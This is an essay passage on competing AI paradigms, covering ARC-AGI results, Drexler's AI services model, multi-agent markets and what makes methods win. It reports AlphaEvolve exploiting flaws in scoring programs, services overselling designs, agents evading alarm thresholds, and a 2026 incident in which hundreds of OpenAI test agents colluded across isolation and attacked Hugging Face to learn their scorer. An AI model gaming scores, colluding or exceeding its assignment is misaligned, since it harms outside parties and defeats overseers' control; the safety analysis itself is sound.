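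AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind presented in 2025, divides the work in a similar way but writes programs instead of proofs. It keeps a population of programs and gives some of the best to Gemini, which suggests changes. A scoring program runs each new version, and the good ones join the population. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 needs. It also found a scheduling rule that freed 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

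Later systems search more efficiently. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, needed only about 150 trial programs to reach a record result on a problem about packing circles into a square. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, which fine-tunes its language model on its own search attempts so that later searches start from better guesses. Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved AlphaEvolve's Erdős bound by continuing to train a model during the search, which suggests that such training can add something to evolutionary search.

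All these systems need an accurate score that a computer can calculate quickly. When Terence Tao and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, it sometimes exploited gaps in their scoring programs instead of solving the problem. Nobody knows how to write such a score for a business plan.

A neural network can also pass the reasoning to a symbolic solver. To plan a hospital's night shifts, for example, a language model can write the staffing rules as equations and call a solver, which finds a roster that meets all of them or proves that none exists. But if the model leaves out a rule, the solver can return a roster that breaks it, even though the solver itself works correctly. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites an experiment in which a hybrid system used almost a hundred times less energy than a purely neural one. He adds that it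 was built for one purpose, whereas he would like a general system that works out for itself what each task needs.

### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, so he designed a test, ARC-AGI-1, that nobody could prepare for. Each puzzle has its own rule and usually about three examples, and solving it takes only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting. He expected language models to fail because, in his view, they retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, and these puzzles offer no pattern to retrieve. As he expected, they did poorly for years, with scores rising only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Brute-force program search had already won the first contest in 2020 with about 20%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the newest version.

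Then OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% in December 2024, and 88% with far more computation. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating, in a comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle, which raises the average time people need from 30 seconds to 300. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0%. By the end of the year, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31%. A harness from the company Poetiq, which made the model refine its answers, raised that to 54% at 38 times the cost. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 scored over 90% in July 2026.

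Part of this rise may come from practice. Chollet and colleagues noticed that a version of Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers may have trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. A model trained this way would need less ability to discover new rules to score well.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games and gives no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A level's score depends on how many actions the AI needed (*a*) compared with a person seeing the game for the first time (*h*):

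*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A total of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean a model finished 62.7% of the games.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
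| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.9% | 99.1% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% |

Infobae, which reports the November scores, puts the best result so far on the standard harness at 81.2%.

### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. On the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, calls the other the Provider Adapter. It also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much this kind of memory affects scores. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh before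 every move, and it lost access to its oldest moves as the game went on. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% on the adapter. Most of the gap must therefore come from keeping track of the game, and little from longer thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is Astra's 62.7%, which is still a rise of 54.9 percentage points in two months.

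### Does this refute Chollet?

Chollet's claim about pretraining has held up, since language models without reasoning still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. His proposed remedy has held up less well. Knoop and Chollet (2024) wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough, but Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with, as far as outsiders can tell, no solver and no separate search program.

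One reply is that search and verification have moved inside the model. Astra invented a compact algebraic shorthand for each game to record objects, rules and plans. Chollet and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought is itself a program in natural language, which reasoning models refine by checking and revising it. This has some merit, since reinforcement learning rewards checking and revising. But if every useful train of thought counts as a program, no result could show that programs are unnecessary. A fairer test is whether the same model performs better with a separate program that a computer can run.

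Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, ran that test. Their agent writes the rules of a game as code. The harness replays every past move to see whether the code predicts it, searches inside the code for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public games in its ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in Schema. On the ten hardest games, Zeng and colleagues then changed one part at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8:

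| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No check during a plan | 52.4% |

So code helps, and stopping as soon as the game departs from the agent's prediction helps even more. Without that check, the agent once took 42 more actions after its prediction had failed, and ran out of energy.

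These are public games, which anyone designing a harness can study, and ARC Prize doesn't count results on them. ARC Prize found that one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that an open entry that won an ARC-AGI-3 prize scored best with all its extra components switched off. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) offers a competing explanation to *Schema*'s, attributing performance on ARC-AGI-3 more to perception than to planning.

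However, Schema also helped on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a simpler harness. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 without it. The smaller gain could mean that longer thinking partly replaces an explicit program, though Schema could have added at most two wins at maximum effort.

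### Very small models that revise their answers

Other researchers have attacked the puzzles with networks thousands of times smaller than a language model. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights. It keeps a vector version of the question *x*, its current answer *y* and a scratchpad *z*, and applies the same small network *f* again and again:

*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), several times

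*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*)

It does this for up to 16 rounds, so it can correct an early mistake. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is even smaller, with only 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and looks for the most compact description of that puzzle's grids. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card.

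Recursion may not explain the Tiny Recursive Model's success. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports almost the same scores with an ordinary small transformer, trained from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half. Both models learn from the examples in the puzzles they will have to solve. They learn impressively well from little data, but they can handle only coloured grids, and nobody has shown that the approach extends to open-ended work.

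Program search can be cheaper still. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two evidently solve different puzzles. But AlexNot relies on handwritten detectors for patterns in grids, and expert systems failed because they needed this kind of labour.

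### Are language-model agents already hybrids?

Marcus now argues that the industry has quietly adopted his view. In an interview in November 2026, he said that companies had been surrounding their models with conventional software since late 2023 while telling the public that progress came from scale. In March, Anthropic had accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. It had more than 500,000 lines, and one study estimated that 98.4% of them were infrastructure around the basic agent loop. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus calls Claude Code "plainly neurosymbolic", although he thinks its symbolic part is a mess.

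Infobae rejects the charge of concealment because OpenAI and Anthropic publish articles about their harnesses, though they call the work software engineering. Marcus still seems right on the broader point that a language model that writes code, runs it and reads the errors is already a hybrid. But the number of lines of code is weak evidence of which part does the thinking. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model, and that most of what remains, apart from the interface, handles safety, permissions and automatic checks. Between March and November, the best score on ARC Prize's standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2%, and that gain came from the models.

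Exact rules are still better than training or instructions at guaranteeing what a model does. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to answer in a fixed format, and the model complied 93% of the time. Compliance reached 100% only when a program blocked every token that would break the format. Similarly, a company can tell an agent never to refund more than $500, but a limit in the payment software works even if the agent doesn't follow the instruction.

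Marcus considers today's additions patches and wants the field to start over. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that rapid gains on it would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The gains came within months. ARC Prize says that Astra has met that standard but doesn't claim that it is AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Chollet is still betting on program synthesis because he thinks it comes closer to optimal learning than deep learning does, according to Summify's machine-made summary of one of his talks. His best remaining argument is cost. Astra needed about half as many actions per level as people did, but its 99.9% run cost around $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13.

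## Could powerful AI be many specialised systems rather than one agent?

Most of the paradigms covered so far would put general ability in a single system. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In this model, AI systems together become able to do everything people can do, and more, without any one system having that range.

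### Drexler's argument

Drexler argues that AI can take over AI research and development one task at a time, such as proposing a network design, writing the training code or comparing test results. Each task it takes over speeds up the rest. The technology then improves itself through a whole research organisation, without any program having to rewrite its own code. This part of his argument has held up well. METR reports that AI has sped up work at Anthropic and that people still run the organisation.

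Drexler then argues that useful tasks have limits in scope and time. A translation service takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It may need to know a lot of history and chemistry to translate well, but a plan for next year wouldn't help it. According to instrumental convergence, a classic argument for AI risk, almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Marvin Minsky's example was a machine that turns everything it can reach into chess-playing hardware to play the best possible game. Drexler replies that the argument applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. Training a service hard for speed and quality would also remove any tendency to do other things, since they waste computing time.

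General ability then comes from the collection of services. If one service develops new ones, the collection can expand to any task a general agent could do. Drexler concludes that an agent with lasting goals of its own would add risk and little value. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he described agents as useful products of the technology but not central to it. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he calls the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", meaning that it is mostly a forecast and partly advice.

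### Designing a chip

Drexler sketches how such services could do engineering design. Suppose an engineer needs a chip for a hearing aid.

1. A conversation service asks her what the chip should do and writes an outline: suppress traffic noise and run for a week on a small battery.
2. A specification service turns the outline into exact limits, such as a power draw below one milliwatt.
3. A design service generates candidates, simulates them, scores them against the limits and stores the good ones for later projects.
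4. Other services look for faults in the best designs and predict what people would object to.
5. The engineer chooses among several designs with different costs and risks, and sends one to the factory.

User complaints go to a separate development service, which trains and tests improved versions before release. No service has the task of improving itself or making the hearing aid succeed in the world.

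The design service could still learn to oversell its work. Say a design is worth 10 if the engineer builds it. She approves it half the time if the description is honest, and nine times in ten if it leaves out a flaw. If the service's reward is the probability of approval times the value, it gets 5 for the honest description and 9 for the one that leaves out the flaw. Drexler would train it on the value *given* that she approves, which is 10 in both cases, so manipulating her doesn't raise the reward. He grants that developers competing for customers may still end up with persuasive services.

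### Tools or agents?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made a related proposal in 2011. He thought even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

The writer Gwern Branwen disputes this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly on commercial grounds. If a person's checks take half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human players at first improved on the program's choices, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

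His other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose their data, their experiments and how long to think. For example, a learner trying to find the point on a scale where the right answer changes from no to yes needs around a hundred randomly chosen examples to locate it within 1% of the scale. If it can choose each example itself, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only seven. Similarly, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman only after it learned from playing against itself as well as from predicting human moves.

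Drexler's example of self-driving cars is a good reply to the argument about learning. Each car acts on its own, but the company pools the whole fleet's experience and trains the next version centrally. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and the company can test the new version before release. The company can therefore choose the data during development, and the product doesn't need open-ended goals.

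His answer to the commercial argument is weaker. He expects people to hand over fast tactical decisions but keep strategic ones, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. That may be true of a board of directors, but most paid work consists of small decisions that nobody wants to approve one by one. AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book warning about superintelligence. The coding agents of 2026, which edit and test programs for long stretches without asking for approval, support this claim.

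### One model in every role

Drexler also expected engineers to build broad systems from specialised parts. In 2019, skills transferred poorly even between similar video games, so he saw little reason to train one system for conversation, driving and AI research together. A driving system, for example, could include a part trained on human behaviour in general. That part would learn from playgrounds that children chase balls, even if the driving data hardly ever showed a child chasing one into the road.

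Pretraining solved that problem in a way he didn't expect. A network that learns to predict all kinds of text learns about playgrounds and roads at once, and it can apply what it learns in one field to another. A developer could now build most of the hearing-aid system from one language model, with different instructions for each role and ordinary software for the simulations. Joint training has beaten specialised parts even in mathematics, where general language models outdid AlphaProof's Olympiad result within a year. Small specialised models remain in use mainly where they are much cheaper, as with the "decision models" Microsoft sells.

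This counts against only part of CAIS. Drexler always allowed a service to have broad knowledge, and a general model can still do a limited job. But he wanted developers to control each component by restricting its size and what it learned, and they can't do that separately for five roles filled by the same network.

They also lose much of the benefit of independent checks. Suppose three reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in one case out of a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all three could miss it in almost 100 cases out of a thousand. Drexler considered diversity among AI systems essential for both catching errors and preventing collusion. A company can restore some of this diversity by using a rival's model as the reviewer, although models trained on much the same text probably share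 some blind spots too.

### When a system of services acts like an agent

A planning service and a purchasing service, run in a continuous loop to meet a profit target, would together behave much like an agent, even if each did only its own job. The planner might even recommend this arrangement. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for almost any goal makes good use of all available resources, and the AI itself is one of the most useful.

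Drexler accepts much of this. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services could develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended. In one of his examples, a reinforcement-learning system with internet access is rewarded when money flows into certain accounts, and it could bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. He thinks someone will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have powerful services for security and advice, so that a new agent won't be far more capable than everything around it.

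### General ability from a network nobody designed

Drexler's services are deliberately engineered. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a less planned case. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them with code, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Suppose each agent does its own step correctly 95% of the time and each of the other three steps 10% of the time. Any agent working alone would produce a correct report about once in a thousand attempts. If each agent did only its own step, together they would succeed 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If each of the three handovers also failed 10% of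 the time, that would fall to 59%. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think that shared standards for communication between agents could matter as much as the agents' own skills.

Such a network could improve gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a program much better at assigning tasks. The network might hire people for the few things it couldn't do. Testing the agents one by one wouldn't reveal what the network could do, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems in many fields that none of their members can solve alone.

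Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best models cost too much for most tasks, which leaves room for many cheap specialists. Businesses do mix models for this reason. But the hypothesis also depends on single models keeping large gaps in their abilities, and those gaps have narrowed. The paper noted that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks, but within months the best model's time horizon was too long for METR's tests to measure. A network of weaker specialists now seems less likely to reach general ability before a single model does, although a network of strong general models could still do more than any one of them.

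### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade services in a controlled market, with four layers of protection. They are frank about the difficulties.

| Layer | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limited contact with the outside world, identities tied to legal owners, automatic halts | The market is useful only if it affects the real world, and every channel out is a possible escape route |
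| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable off switch | Safer agents may cost more and lose business |
| Monitoring | Human overseers, analysis of which agents are forming a powerful group | Agents may learn to stay just below the alarm thresholds |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central controls |

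Several of the market rules work through prices. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a fee for making everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. Before accepting a risky job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating gains an agent $1,000 and overseers catch one cheat in ten, the bond has to exceed $10,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Bonds therefore don't remove the need for good monitoring.

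Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions without understanding what happens inside each agent. This approach requires somebody to build the market before the agents start dealing with each other. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), notes that an agent economy can also arise spontaneously, with open borders, so that agents simply take part in the human economy. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes another architecture for agent economies, which monitors single agents and pairs but cannot detect a powerful group as it forms. The paper lists this as an open gap, along with the problem that agents that behave well individually may not behave well as a group.

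### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran into that problem in July 2026, while testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

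According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The group was therefore not a patchwork of specialist models, but its agents did specialise by dividing up the work. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. The group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone, which is one of the signs Tomašev and colleagues would look for, though only in one field.

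The incident is evidence against relying on limited tasks for safety. Every agent had a narrow assignment with a clear end, but hundreds took part in the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. Drexler could object that these were general agents under heavy pressure to succeed, with none of the structure he recommends. But companies are building general agents, so his safety argument applies to fewer of the systems they use.

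Bonds and fines would have been unreliable here too. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the "collective". A penalty deters an agent that protects its own score or balance, but it may not deter one that accepts a loss to help the group. Penalising the agents' owner would avoid this problem, because the owner bears the loss whichever agent causes it.

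The investigators could at least read what the agents had written to each other, which would have been much harder if the agents had exchanged vectors. But there was so much text that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could redact the report. One investigator, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot.

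We can't tell from a single incident how often agents will act together like this. This one required impossible tasks, an unusually persistent model and an unintended way to communicate. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in that experiment, and at that scale a few agents that find a way to communicate can quickly draw in hundreds of others.

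## What decides which paradigm wins?

A paradigm wins partly for practical reasons. It has to improve with more compute, run well on existing chips, have enough data to learn from, earn money before it is finished, and suit the tools and people available. Drexler's proposal for AI made up of many specialised services lost ground partly because a single pretrained model was easier to build.

### Turning compute into ability

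*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) attributes the success of general methods to the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation for search or learning eventually does better. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used detailed knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

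A made-up example shows how this happens. A handcrafted method starts with half the error rate of a general one, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts its errors by 10%, compared with 20% for the general method. After *n* such increases, the handcrafted method's error rate is proportional to 0.5 × 0.9^*n* and the general method's to 0.8^*n*, so the general method takes the lead at *n* = 6. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, the general method would take the lead in less than nine years. If compute only doubled each year, it would take twenty years, and the handcrafted method would be the better choice for most of a researcher's career.

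The lesson also has exceptions, since a little human knowledge of the right kind evidently remains useful at scale. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. The lesson also doesn't settle whether language models, JEPAs or David Silver's agents will win, because all of them learn and can use more compute. The outcome depends on how steeply each one improves with compute, and language models have by far the longest measured curve.

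### Fit with the chips that exist

Scaling curves usually count arithmetic operations, but chips do some kinds of operation much faster than others. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Its main example is deep learning. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were very slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games, could do many simple operations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did it with two processor cores and four GPUs.

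Transformers had a similar advantage over recurrent networks such as the LSTM. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a state vector *h*:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

In a traditional recurrent network, the GPU can't compute the state at token 500 until it has computed the state at token 499. Training on a 1,000-token passage therefore takes 1,000 steps in a row, which leaves much of the GPU idle. A transformer's calculation for one token doesn't need the previous token's result from the same layer. Since the whole text is known during training, the GPU can process all 1,000 tokens together in a few large matrix multiplications.

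Besides being faster, the transformer needed fewer operations than the LSTM to reach the same loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds and compared them by number of operations, which removes the benefit of using the chip better. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gap was 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models. So the transformer would probably have won even on chips that ran both designs equally well.

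Designers of newer recurrent networks have adapted them to GPUs. In state space models such as Mamba, the update is linear in the old state:

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

Two updates in a row give *a*₂*a*₁*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂), which has the same form as a single update. The chip can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, processing 1,000 tokens in about ten rounds.

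Some ideas don't adapt so easily. Hooker describes capsule networks, a design for recognising how the parts of an object fit together, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so chipmakers optimise for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, which refines many tokens at once. Text diffusion seems a poor example, since diffusion language models usually use transformers and run well on GPUs. Brain-like AGI could be at greater risk of neglect, because nobody knows which operations it would need.

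### Something to learn from

Convolutional networks could read handwritten digits in 1989, but they needed far more examples and more powerful chips to recognise everyday objects. The ImageNet contest supplied over a million labelled photographs, and in 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet, trained on two GPUs, got 15% of its answers wrong, while the runner-up got 26% wrong.

Developers of language models were lucky that people had already filled the internet with text for other reasons, and they have since got much better at selecting it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effect of newer model designs with that of newer training text. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data engineering explains most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Any architecture that learns from text can use that data, so it gives transformers no advantage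 over Mamba, but it gives all such architectures an advantage over a robot's world model or an agent that starts with no human data.

This advantage may not extend to learning on the job. One objection to forecasts of very fast progress is that today's methods would need millions of recorded examples of every occupation, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such bottlenecks would slow progress but not stop it. If the bottlenecks are severe, a paradigm that learns from fewer examples will be much more valuable.

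### Earning money before it is finished

Gamers paid for each new generation of GPUs, so GPUs improved for decades before deep learning needed them. The Connection Machine, a parallel computer built for AI in 1985, had no such market, and its maker went bankrupt after it lost its military research funding.

Language models have had paying customers at every stage since the first chatbots, even though none of them was powerful AI. World models already generate images and help train self-driving cars, Transformer reports, and LeCun's AMI Labs wants to work with companies in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Brain-like AGI would be the hardest to fund through early customers if, as Steven Byrnes expects, language models can do everything its early versions can do, and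 do it better. But if he is also right that it could train on a single gaming chip, it would need very little money.

### Shared tools and people

Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logic but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this helped symbolic AI stay dominant for so long. Today's tools favor neural networks. Free software such as PyTorch calculates the derivatives for gradient descent automatically, and thousands of engineers know how to use it. World models and deep reinforcement learning benefit from this as much as language models do. A method that doesn't use gradient descent would need its own tools and its own experts.

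Researchers also move towards approaches that have already succeeded. In 2024 François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because leading labs had stopped publishing their research and language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Since then LeCun, Silver and others have raised large sums for different approaches, so rival ideas can get funding, at least when well-known researchers propose them.

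### How an early lead can become permanent

All these advantages grow as more people adopt a method, an effect economists call increasing returns. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, used a simple model to show that chance can then decide the winner.

Suppose AI labs choose between methods A and B, one lab after another. Half of them work on text and prefer A, and half work on robots and prefer B. At the start, a lab's favourite is worth 10 to it and the other method 7.5. Every lab that adopts a method makes it worth 1 more to all later labs, because its tools and designs improve. The labs know all this, but the order in which they come to choose is random. Here is one possible run:

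| Lab | Works on | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | Robots | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | Text | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | Text | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | Robots | 10.5 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | Text | 13 | 9.5 | A | 2 |
| 7 | Text | 14 | 9.5 | A | 3 |
| 8 | Robots | 12.5 | 12 | A | 4 |

The eighth lab works on robots but chooses A, and so will every lab after it. If labs 4, 6 and 7 had worked on robots, B would have led by three after the seventh choice and won. Until one method leads by three, each choice moves A's lead over B up or down by one at random. In general, if text labs switch to B once it leads by *l*, and robot labs switch to A once it leads by *u*, A wins with probability *l*/(*l* + *u*). Here *l* and *u* are both 3, so each method has an even chance of winning.

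A subsidy of 1 for B would have changed the eighth lab's choice. After a hundred more adoptions of A, the subsidy would have to be more than 100. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, because adopters may choose whatever they think others will choose.

The worse technology can also win. If all the labs had preferred A and each adoption of B would have added 2 to its value instead of 1, they would still all have chosen A. After a hundred adoptions, A would have been worth 110, whereas B would have been worth 207.5 if they had all chosen it instead.

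Arthur's examples include petrol cars, which gained a small lead over steam cars in the 1890s, and the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout stopped early typewriters from jamming. Economists disagree about how often harmful lock-in happens. An encyclopedia article on FindLaw argues that it requires a better alternative that people know about and could switch to without high costs. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a keyboard faster than QWERTY was weak.

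The history of AI gives some support to sceptics of lock-in. Google Translate switched to LSTMs in 2016, and transformers, published a year later, still displaced them across the field within a few years. Switching was easy because transformers used the same text, the same GPUs and much of the same software. Lock-in could more plausibly hold back a paradigm that needs different chips, data and skills. Even then, a large lab can try several methods at once, whereas each adopter in Arthur's model makes one permanent choice.

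### Seven hundred to one

AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about 700 times as much capital spending for 2026, about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

This is a crude measure of how much more money language models get. AMI's money has to last several years and cover salaries as well as computers, while the $725 billion is for one year and excludes salaries. Much of the $725 billion goes on data centres that serve customers, including cloud customers whose work doesn't involve language models. Some of the companies spending it also work on rival methods. Google DeepMind builds world models, and Meta kept publishing JEPA research after LeCun left.

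If one of the four large companies, with an average share of the spending, adopted the rival method, it could match everything AMI has raised by redirecting 0.6% of one year's budget. GPU data centres can train a JEPA as well as a language model, so this spending would help any rival method that runs on the same chips. The funding gap can therefore delay the discovery that a rival method works, but it would do much less to delay the method's spread afterwards. A larger company that copied the start-up's method could even overtake it.

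### Rivals to the transformer at equal compute

Some researchers have compared architectures under equal conditions, which reduces the effect of budgets and early leads. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), by Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia, compared models with 8 billion weights trained on the same text, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state space models matched or beat the transformer on many tests, but did worse when they had to copy something exactly from their input, such as one number from a long phone book. These models keep a running summary of the text that has a fixed size, so it can't hold every detail. A hybrid in which attention made up 7% of the layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) is also a hybrid, with a recurrent design in three of every four layers.

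The xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, also does well. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck and colleagues, some of whom helped invent the architecture, trained models with up to 7 billion weights and found that xLSTMs reached a lower loss than transformers for the same compute.

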